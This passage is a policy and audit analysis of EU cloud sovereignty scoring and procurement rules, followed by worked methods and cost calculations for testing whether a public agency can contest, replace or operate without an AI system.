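| Operational (15%) | 90 | 3 | 60 | 2 |
| Supply chain (20%) | 70 | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| Technology (15%) | 90 | 3 | 60 | 2 |
| Security (10%) | 100 | 4 | 70 | 2 |
| Environmental (5%) | 100 | 4 | 60 | 2 |
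| **Overall** | **73.5** | **1** | **70.5** | **2** |

Atlas wins on the weighted average. If the minimum is SEAL-2 on every objective, the Commission rejects Atlas and Linden wins.

The average lets a bidder offset a weakness in one area with strengths in others. Atlas is 70 points behind on the legal objective, but this lowers its overall score by only 7 points, and its lead in operations and technology adds 9. A bidder with no points on the legal objective and full marks on the rest would score 90%.

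CISPE, a trade association of cloud providers in Europe, makes this objection in *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025). It compares sovereignty to organic food, which either qualifies for the label or doesn't, and argues that an average of weighted averages leaves room to hide "inconvenient truths".

The Commission's guidance largely avoids this problem by giving the level priority over the score. The score only ranks bids that have reached the minimum level, so Atlas could not qualify through good engineering. But the average can still hide weaknesses above the minimum. If Atlas moved its European business into a separate legal entity, raising it to SEAL-2 and 50 points on the legal objective, it would qualify and beat Linden by 76.5 to 70.5, even though Linden would still be better protected against a foreign government's order.

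A SEAL-2 bidder is unlikely to beat one at SEAL-4, although PPC Land, a marketing news site, warned that this could happen. The same answers determine points and levels, so a bidder at SEAL-4 throughout should have close to full marks. But Atlas's narrower win over Linden is quite possible. A buyer who finds it unacceptable has to raise the minimum on the legal objective to SEAL-3, which the framework allows.

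It would also help if the Commission raised each objective's share of points to the power of its weight and multiplied the results. A very low score on one objective would then count for more, and a zero would make the whole score zero. The original Atlas would score 67.7 and Linden 69.4, so Linden would win even without a minimum.

Other buyers should also be careful about copying the weights. The legal and security objectives carry only 10% each because the Commission took into account that its tender already had substantial safeguards in both areas. A town council that used the same weights without those safeguards would give too little weight to legal risk.

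As an alternative to a score, CISPE (2026) offers "sovereign" and "resilient" badges for individual cloud services. The badges rely at first on the supplier's declaration, and independent certification is to follow within six months. A badge is easier to understand than a percentage, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two services that both have it.

### The Commission's own purchase

The European Commission (2026) announced four winners on 17 April 2026 for cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. It had set the minimum at SEAL-2.

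| Winner | Partners | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom (Luxembourg) | OVHcloud, CleverCloud | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT (Germany) | – | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway (France) | – | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus (Belgium) | S3NS, Clarence, Mistral | SEAL-2 |

CISPE predicted that most European providers would score lower than the biggest foreign cloud companies. The winners' levels don't support that prediction, but outsiders can't properly check it because the Commission didn't announce the scores or the losing bidders.

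No winner reached SEAL-4. In its guidance, the Commission accepts that this level is not realistic today because Europe depends on others for chips and hardware. But it overstated the protection SEAL-3 offers when it announced the winners, describing services at that level as "immune" from supply chain disruption by parties outside the EU. If foreign chips stopped arriving, servers already in place would keep running, but the supplier could not add capacity and would eventually struggle to replace broken machines.

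### Foreign technology run by European companies

Proximus is likely to be the most disputed winner. Its partner S3NS is a joint venture between Google Cloud and Thales, a French defence and technology company. The service uses Google's technology, but only EU companies operate it. The Commission presented this as evidence that non-European technology can reach the minimum level under strict conditions.

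According to the guidance, a SEAL-2 service would keep running if a foreign supplier withdrew, but it would no longer get updates or security patches. Its users would therefore have to move before the software became unsafe. If a ministry needed about seven months to leave a cloud, as the Pentagon did to replace Claude, and could safely run the cloud unpatched for only two months, it would be exposed for five months. If it had practised the move and could finish in six weeks, SEAL-2 might be enough.

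Some critics think the Commission's approach is too hard on arrangements like this one. Bitkom's *Assessing Cloud Sovereignty* (2026) recommends that buyers recognise joint ventures as a way to reduce dependence, and give more weight to technical controls such as customer-side encryption. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, has some American members. Customer-side encryption does protect secrecy, since a foreign government can't read the data without the key, but it doesn't stop that government from ordering the supplier to end the service.

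CISPE has the opposite complaint, that a foreign-controlled company can make up lost points by investing in Europe or joining EU schemes. It has a good case, because the strategic objective includes investment, jobs and participation in EU initiatives, which benefit Europe's economy but have little bearing on who could switch off the service. An American company could build a data centre in Spain and still have to close it to customers if the US government ordered it to. A buyer that wants to reward local investment could use a separate criterion outside the sovereignty score.

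### Protection and quality

The same criteria also raise the suspicion that sovereignty is a pretext for favouring European suppliers. Fermigier (2025), in *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal*, found a "striking convergence" between the framework and a proposal from EuroStack, an industry initiative. He meant this as praise, but EuroStack had published its criteria as part of a plan for a "Buy European" law.

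The Commission had already argued that minimum levels create "a level playing field", in a statement quoted by InfoQ (2025). It also required the winners to show that their technology was reliable and up to date, and said afterwards that EU providers were "closing the gap", which implies that a gap remains. Bitkom reports that 78% of German companies worry about depending on a few non-European providers, but that companies are generally unwilling to accept worse performance, fewer functions or higher costs to avoid this dependence.

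The minimum level is more likely than the score to leave a buyer with a worse product. Suppose the sovereignty score makes up 20% of the final mark, and a local bidder is 20 points ahead on it. That lead is worth 4 points, which a rival can cancel with a 5-point lead on everything else. A much worse product would therefore still lose, unless the minimum level excluded its better rivals. Bitkom suggests reserving high levels for security-critical work, which seems sensible.

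### From a tender to a law

Bitkom reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, based its own criteria for cloud services on the framework. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would apply sovereignty levels to public purchases throughout the EU. The table combines a summary in digital-magazin's *Cloud* with Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

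| Proposed level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data centres in the EU | 70% |
| 2 | No state outside the EU can switch the service off remotely | 20% |
| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU, with European staff | 9% |
| 4 | Full control and transparency of the supply chain | About 1% |

The proposal relies much more on minimum levels than on points. Public bodies would have to buy services of at least level 1, and those whose work helps preserve public order would need level 2, 3 or 4. They could make an exception if no suitable service existed or the cost was disproportionate. In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, buyers would also give credit for contributions to European industry, but it would have to be "ancillary and not decisive".

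Independent auditors would check services at levels 2 to 4. This would fix a problem in the Commission's own tender, where it relied on bidders' declarations and evaluating them took considerable effort.

Nine days after the Commission published the proposal, the American order cut off Claude Fable 5. Mondaq says this gave the sovereignty agenda new prominence. Level 1, where the Commission expects most government data to be, would be a weak defence against such an order because it concerns the location of the data centres, and a foreign-owned company would still have to obey its own government.

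Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), written with a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, concludes that the law would probably preserve the status quo. CISPE liked the definitions at level 3 and above, but its *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) warns that subcontractors could get around them. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that other critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory.

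In November 2026 the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal presented a draft report, which is not Parliament's final position. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) explains that the two members feared "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing", and wanted common standards and accredited auditors. They would also require private companies in critical sectors to assess whether they need level 2, 3 or 4 for their most important activities, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*.

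### What the score leaves out

The sovereignty score does not measure whether the buyer's staff could contest the service's outputs or work without it. The operational objective covers whether Europe has enough people to run the cloud, but not whether a ministry has staff who can do its work when the cloud is down. Although the data objective covers records of how people use an AI model, it does not cover whether the model's answers are right or how someone could get a wrong one changed.

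Suppose a benefits agency uses a French AI model on French servers to flag suspicious claims. The service could get the highest sovereignty score even if no caseworker could tell a correct flag from a wrong one and nobody remembered how to assess a claim by hand. EU control also doesn't give the agency control, because a French supplier can raise its prices, change its model or go bankrupt like any other.

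The framework covers the ability to replace a service better. The operational and technology objectives, which together carry 30% of the weight, include how easily customers can move and whether the service uses open standards. But the Commission assesses this from bidders' answers and documents, whereas EU banks have to test their exit plans.

Leaving the buyer's staff out of a score for comparing suppliers makes sense, because the staff are the same whichever supplier wins. It makes less sense after the purchase, when the Commission may use the results to decide which systems to put on which supplier's cloud. A payroll office that can repeat last month's payments by hand could reasonably use a SEAL-2 service. An emergency call centre that can no longer work on paper needs a higher level, or a paper system and staff who have practised using it. The proposed law would require governments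 to consider the effects of a service disruption when they choose a level, and they can't judge those effects without knowing what their staff can still do by hand.

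## How an auditor can weigh reliability against independence

The Commission's score leaves out the buyer's own staff. Auditors are usually responsible for finding out what those staff can do. Internal auditors report to an organisation's board, and national audit offices examine public bodies on behalf of parliaments.

### What auditors look for now

A common starting point is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes that organisations should aim for, and several are close to the abilities to contest, replace and operate without an AI system.

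| Ability | Closest outcomes | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | People can report problems and appeal; monitoring plans cover appeal and override | Evidence that staff find wrong outputs and change them |
| Replace | The organisation has contingency processes for failures of high-risk systems from outside suppliers | A second system that has done the work, and a time limit for the move |
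| Operate without | Managers take account of workable non-AI alternatives; someone can disengage or deactivate a system | Staff who have recently done the work by hand |

NIST attaches no time limits or pass marks to these outcomes, and it is now revising the framework. Some outcomes are also narrower than they look. One is that an organisation can deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, but Fable 5 was working much as intended when its customers lost access to it. Another is that managers consider non-AI alternatives when they decide what resources AI risks require, which they can do without trying one. NIST's later profile for generative AI goes further, with actions to identify over-reliance on third parties and to test and manage the risks of fallback, according to the copy on myctrl.tools.

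British public auditors have concentrated on suppliers. Drawing on its past reports about digital purchases, the National Audit Office concluded in *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) that subscription services such as cloud computing were replacing outsourcing and government-owned systems, and that government had been slow to adapt. ICAEW's *NAO rethink on government big tech procurement needed* (2025) adds that government does not ultimately control the cloud and AI services it rents.

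The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (May 2026) suggests that audit committees of public bodies ask whether leaders know enough to challenge suppliers, whether the organisation has a plan to retain critical skills, and whether it manages the loss of control that can come with outside providers. The critical skills are mainly those needed to use, build and maintain AI, so a benefits office could have all of them and still employ nobody who can assess a claim by hand.

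In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve European audit offices examined how well governments were prepared to introduce AI. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) lists a shortage of specialists and unresolved security issues as obstacles. But even a government that is well prepared to introduce AI can be poorly prepared to operate without it.

According to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*, a committee of British members of parliament wants the government to end Palantir's contract for a large health service data platform and publish a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026. Such a plan would be useful for replacing the system, though only a rehearsal could show that it works.

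Auditors' professional codes use "independence" in a different sense, to mean an auditor's freedom from compromising interests. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, object that the codes treat this freedom as either present or absent. They also point out that Britain's 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI recommends independent testers and logs without saying how independent the testers must be or how much a log proves.

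### One test for each ability

This example uses an invented benefits agency that decides 100,000 applications a year. An outside supplier's AI recommends a decision on each one, and caseworkers approve or change it. About 1% of the final decisions are wrong. The pass marks below are illustrative. A real organisation should set its own before the test, based on how much error and delay the people it serves can tolerate, much as British banks set impact tolerances.

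| Ability | Procedure | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | Plant 100 wrong recommendations over three months | Planted errors that staff correct | 88 within five working days |
| Contest | Re-examine 100 rejected appeals | Appeals that the agency should have upheld | No more than 5 |
| Replace | Move the work to a second system, on a date the auditor chooses | Time until it handles a full day's work; errors in 1,000 past cases | 20 working days; no more than 20 errors |
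| Operate without | Switch off the AI for a week, on a date drawn by lot | Volume completed; errors in a sample of 300 | The week's usual volume; no more than 14 errors |

**Contesting.** The auditor changes 100 sound recommendations into wrong ones that resemble the system's real mistakes. One trusted official knows which ones were changed, and if a caseworker approves one, the official stops it before a letter goes out. The changes are spread over three months and affect one recommendation in 250. A much higher rate would make the agency look better at catching errors than it is, because people check more carefully when they keep finding them.

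The auditor should record separately whether a caseworker noticed each error, reported it and got it changed. At Wimbledon, Pavlyuchenkova noticed and reported an error within seconds, but this did little to help her. The pass mark is 88 out of 100 because of sampling error. A team that corrects 80 out of 100 errors could have a true correction rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%, so an auditor who wants to be confident that the rate is at least 80% has to require more than 80 corrections.

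To test the appeals process, which planted errors do not cover, the auditor can have an experienced caseworker re-examine rejected appeals without seeing the AI's recommendation or the earlier ruling. The auditor should also check whether applicants could get the records they needed, which the sub-postmasters could not. The number of successful appeals is a poor substitute for these checks, because an agency can keep that number low by making it hard to appeal.

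The time needed to replace the system is counted from when the auditor announces that the supplier has gone, and includes security approval, rebuilding and retraining. The agency is not allowed to ask the old supplier for help. It first tries the second system on 1,000 past applications with known answers, which is enough to tell a 1% error rate from 3% but not from 1.5%. The second system then processes a full day's live applications, while the old system's recommendations stay in force so that the second system's errors don't affect applicants.

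The auditor must also find out what the AI system and its fallback share. Ghanem and Al-Bander list the components whose failures a system inherits: the underlying model, the data used to adjust it, the tools and connectors, the safety filters and the hosting. They use the list to judge whether an AI auditor is independent of the AI it audits, but it applies equally well to a fallback. A second supplier that rents the same model on the same cloud would pass the rehearsal but fail if the emergency was an outage of that model or cloud.

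**Operating without the AI.** The auditor picks the week at random so managers cannot arrange for retired experts to return. The staff tested include recent recruits, who may never have learned to do the work by hand. Independent assessors then re-decide 300 of the hand-worked cases. A team with a true error rate of 3% would pass about 96% of the time, while a team with a rate of 12% would almost never pass. The AI can keep running out of caseworkers' sight, so an assessor can step in if it disagrees with a caseworker about an urgent case.

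A week-long drill shows whether staff can start working without the system, but not whether they could continue for two months. The report of the drill should also state which cases it covered, which it left out and why. Otherwise, an agency could pass by leaving out all the complicated cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend such statements for audit records in general, because a genuine record can still be incomplete.

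### Who can stop or change the system

The agency's position depends on what others can do to it, as well as on the abilities the tests measure. Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, says an organisation has *bounded sovereignty* when it has only partial access to the AI it relies on. Lim defines sovereignty over a layer of the system as being able to observe or act on that layer without the supplier's continuing cooperation. The layers are the data, the model, the infrastructure, and the interaction between user and model, which includes logs and the points where someone can intervene. In Lim's invented example, a payments operator has no access to the model and partial access to the other three layers.

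An auditor can turn the same idea into a map of actions. This one is for the benefits agency.

| Action | Who can take it | Notice to the agency | Last demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule one recommendation | Any caseworker | – | Daily |
| Stop using the AI | Head of operations, in office hours | – | Last drill |
| Move to the second system | Head of operations, with security approval | – | Never |
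| Change the model or its limits | Supplier | 30 days | Last month |
| Keep the old version | Supplier | – | Never |
| Withdraw the service | Supplier, its cloud host or its government | 90 days from the supplier, none from the others | Never |
| Export the model's logs | Supplier | – | Never |

The last column is the most useful because it separates rights that people have exercised from rights that exist only in a contract. The map also shows unintended gaps. In this agency, nobody can stop the AI at night, and only the party most likely to want to retire an old version can keep it running.

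### Good paperwork and quiet records

An organisation that expects an audit may prepare for the audit instead of an outage. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a similar problem between an AI supplier and its customer. The supplier decides how open to inspection its system will be and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the customer can act on what it finds, and switching costs weaken its threat to change supplier. If the switching cost is *s*, the customer keeps only 1 ÷ (1 + *s*) of its leverage.

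A locked-in customer therefore monitors less, regulators get less evidence, and the supplier has less reason to prevent harm. The supplier still meets buyers' requirements for documents and inspections, but does no more than that. Burnat and Davidson call this *proxy compliance*. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing.

| Setting | Switching cost (*s*) | Strength of independent audit | Chance of harm |
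|---|---|---|---|
| Locked in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 37% |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In this example, an audit strength of about 0.42 would be enough to eliminate harm even if the customer stayed locked in. The numbers are illustrative, and harm is unlikely to fall to zero in practice. But it is plausible that stronger audits reduce harm, which supports giving auditors their own access instead of relying on what the supplier chooses to disclose.

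Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can become a ceremony, since the auditor and the organisation may both benefit from looking rigorous. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, discuss the related worry that people who complete a checklist may believe they have met the requirement behind it. The tests above are somewhat harder to fake because the auditor picks the dates and cases and measures the work itself. But managers will aim only for the pass mark, so the auditor should change the planted errors and scenarios every year.

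An audit can also fail because the auditor has the same blind spots as the system. Suppose an AI system and an AI auditor each miss a share *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, both miss 1% when their misses are unrelated, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and the full 10% when it is 1. One estimate is that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the supplier's own logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumptions, including that 90% of the auditing agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent. It is therefore sensible for an auditor to use people or a different model to mark the tests.

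Few complaints and no scandals are weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a United Nations index of online public services and a database of publicly reported AI incidents. When a country's index rose by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the chance that the database recorded any incident there the following year fell by about ten percentage points. The evidence is thin, with 80 observations and significance only at the 10% level. A second method gave a clearer result but covered only six of the countries. Across all ten, the index did not predict the number of incidents per person.

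Niu suggests that capable administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them, but accepts that they may instead be safer, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show that the first explanation is possible, because both happened in highly digitised administrations and harm built up for a long time before it became a public scandal. Robodebt made welfare recipients disprove the debts that an automated system had calculated, much as the Post Office did with sub-postmasters.

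Planted errors can help an auditor tell the two explanations apart inside a single organisation. A year without complaints at the benefits agency is reassuring if its caseworkers correct 90 of the 100 planted errors, but not if they correct only 20. Niu proposes further safeguards, such as logging the evidence that an AI system retrieved but left out, requiring a written counter-argument before important decisions, and letting someone outside the project team block a release. These would help people contest an output, but staff could soon treat the counter-argument as a formality.

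### What a fallback is worth

Suppose the agency has a 10% chance each year of losing its AI for 60 days. About 16,438 applications would arrive in that time. Each wrong decision costs €1,000, counting the harm to the applicant and the work of putting it right, and each long delay costs €500. With a practised fallback, staff can decide every application and get 3% wrong. Without one, they can decide only 40% and get 12% of those wrong, while the other 60% have to wait.

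| | Practised fallback | No practised fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Applications decided | 16,438 | 6,575 |
| Cost of errors | €0.49m | €0.79m |
| Applications delayed | 0 | 9,863 |
| Cost of delay | €0 | €4.93m |
| **Total loss** | **€0.49m** | **€5.72m** |

The fallback saves about €5.23 million in an outage. The chance of an outage in any year is 10%, so the fallback is worth about €0.52 million a year.

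To keep it, 40 people who normally do other work decide 5,000 applications a year by hand, or about 125 each. At €45 an application, their time costs €225,000. They also make 100 more errors than the AI process would have made on the same applications, at a cost of €100,000. The total is €325,000, so the fallback is worth keeping. The break-even chance of an outage is

€0.325m ÷ €5.23m ≈ 6%.

An auditor can use this figure without knowing the true chance of a long loss, which nobody can estimate well. The auditor only needs to judge whether that chance is clearly above or below 6% a year. The Next Web (2026) reports that 39% of UK firms had an outage in the past year that began with a large American cloud provider, but few of those outages can have lasted close to 60 days.

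The result depends most on the cost of a delay. If a delay cost €100 instead of €500, the break-even chance would rise to about 25%, and the agency could reasonably do without the fallback. At a 10% chance of an outage, the fallback pays for itself only if a delay costs more than about €300. Including staff time during the outage, which the table leaves out, would raise the original break-even chance only to about 7%.

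A more accurate AI would barely change the calculation. If the AI process made half as many errors, the fallback would still save about €0.52 million a year, and its cost would rise slightly to €0.35 million because hand-worked cases would have more errors relative to the AI process.

### What the average leaves out

The €500 per delay figure covers both applicants who can easily wait and a few who may lose their homes. If 1% of the delayed applicants were evicted, that would be about 99 households, and later payments would not undo the damage. The agency should therefore identify its urgent cases and set a separate limit for them. If 5% of applications are urgent, about 820 would arrive during the outage. A small, practised team could handle those even if the agency decided a full fallback was too expensive.

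The calculation also treats an outage as an accident, but a supplier can threaten to cause one. A supplier that knows the agency would lose €5.72 million without its AI can demand a large price rise at renewal. With a practised fallback, the agency can refuse, so the fallback is useful even in years without an outage. Public bodies need this protection too. The National Audit Office's *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works* describes some technology suppliers as bigger than government.

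Several organisations can also lose the same system at once. Suppose 20 agencies like this one, none with a practised fallback, use the same model. Their average yearly loss is the same whether their outages are independent or simultaneous. But if the model becomes unavailable to all of them at once, they lose about €114 million within 60 days, and no agency can borrow staff from another. They would also compete for a replacement, like banks leaving the same failed supplier. To look for this risk, a national audit office could combine the agencies' maps, much as EU supervisors combine banks' registers, and check which suppliers, models and cloud hosts recur.

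### Three decision rules

An organisation can often have both reliability and independence, since it can usually add a fallback to whichever system it prefers. The two conflict when the more accurate system is also harder to leave. Suppose the agency must choose between two systems. System A errs in 0.7% of cases but keeps the case files on the supplier's servers, so during an outage the agency also loses access to the files and has no possible fallback. System B errs in 1% of cases and leaves the files with the agency.

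| Average yearly cost | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in normal use | €0.70m | €1.00m |
| Keeping the fallback | – | €0.325m |
| Expected loss from outages | €0.57m | €0.05m |
| **Total** | **€1.27m** | **€1.37m** |
| Loss if an outage happens | €5.72m | €0.49m |

An auditor who puts reliability first chooses System A and uses independence only to break ties. This rule is reasonable when an interruption does little harm, as in tennis, but it is a poor one for an agency whose applicants need the money to live on, because it ignores the outage.

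A weighted score does count the outage. If the weights are the costs in the table, System A still wins narrowly. The two systems cost about the same at a 12% chance of an outage, and System B is cheaper above that. The choice depends on whether the chance is 10% or 12%, which nobody can know. Using points and percentages would only make this problem harder to see.

Requiring a minimum level of independence excludes System A, which cannot pass the switch-off drill. The agency then pays about €0.10 million more a year on average, but loses over €5 million less in an outage. The extra cost is like an insurance premium, and it seems worth paying for this agency. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same principle to audits. They rate each audit by the lowest of its three independence grades, so excellent evidence cannot make up for an auditor under the wrong person's control.

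The difficulty is deciding how high to set the minimum. Lim offers six criteria for how much access an organisation needs, which adapt well to this purpose:

- how severe and reversible the worst outcome is;
- whether the organisation could detect a failure by the means it has;
- how many other suppliers it could turn to;
- whether its staff and regulator have the skill to use the access they get;
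- whether restricting what the AI may do would be cheaper than buying more control;
- whether it could share the cost with others.

Lim calls these a rubric and does not weight them. For the benefits agency, severity is a reason to set a high minimum for urgent claims and a lower one for routine changes of address. The 20 agencies could share one reserve team for local failures, but the team would be far too small if they all lost the same model.

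The best use of the three rules is probably to set a minimum for each important service, choose the most reliable system that meets it, and use a score only to separate close candidates. The Commission's cloud tender also applied minimum levels before scoring. But if no available system meets the minimum, insisting on it could leave people with a worse service every day to protect them from a rare outage. The agency should then be able to make an exception that must end by a set date.

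### Harm to people whose cases staff work by hand

That concern also applies to the fallback. In the example, processing 5,000 applications by hand for practice causes 100 extra wrong decisions every year, because people make mistakes more often than the AI process does. The fallback prevents about 300 errors in an outage, or an average of 30 a year. If only errors counted, the agency would do better without the fallback, which causes about 70 more wrong decisions a year than it prevents.

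The fallback is justified in this example only because it also prevents an average of 986 long delays a year. Supporters of independence have to acknowledge that some applicants receive worse decisions because of the fallback, and that these applicants get nothing in return if no outage comes. An auditor who counts only the staff time the fallback takes overlooks this harm to applicants.

The agency can avoid most of this harm by separating practice from the final decision. Caseworkers can decide 5,000 applications without seeing the AI's recommendation while the normal process runs alongside, with a senior caseworker settling any disagreements. Practice then causes few extra errors, and the fallback's cost falls to about €225,000 plus the senior caseworker's time. This lowers the break-even chance of an outage to a little over 4%. The comparison could also improve decisions, since the normal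 process would get about 50 of those applications wrong and the second opinion would expose many of these errors. It would also help the agency notice if an update had made the AI worse.

People may try less hard if they know that their answer won't count. The agency could withhold which of their decisions will take effect, or reward accuracy whether or not a decision takes effect. It is an open question whether these measures preserve skill as well as real responsibility does.

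This method does not work everywhere. For example, a second doctor cannot repeat a patient's colonoscopy just for practice. In such work, people can train on simulators, or the AI can run in the background and alert them only when it detects something they have missed. If neither is possible and the AI is much better than people, practising on patients without it may be unacceptable. It would then be better to spend the money on a second system.

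Whether staff should decide cases by hand during an outage or wait depends on their error rate and on what errors and delays cost. At the benefits agency, an error costs €1,000 and a delay costs €500. Practised staff make errors in 3% of cases, an expected cost of €30 per case, and unpractised staff in 12%, an expected cost of €120, so working by hand is clearly better than waiting for both groups. If each error cost €10,000, the expected cost would be €300 per case for practised staff, who should still go ahead, but €1,200 for unpractised staff, so applicants would be better off waiting if only unpractised staff were available.
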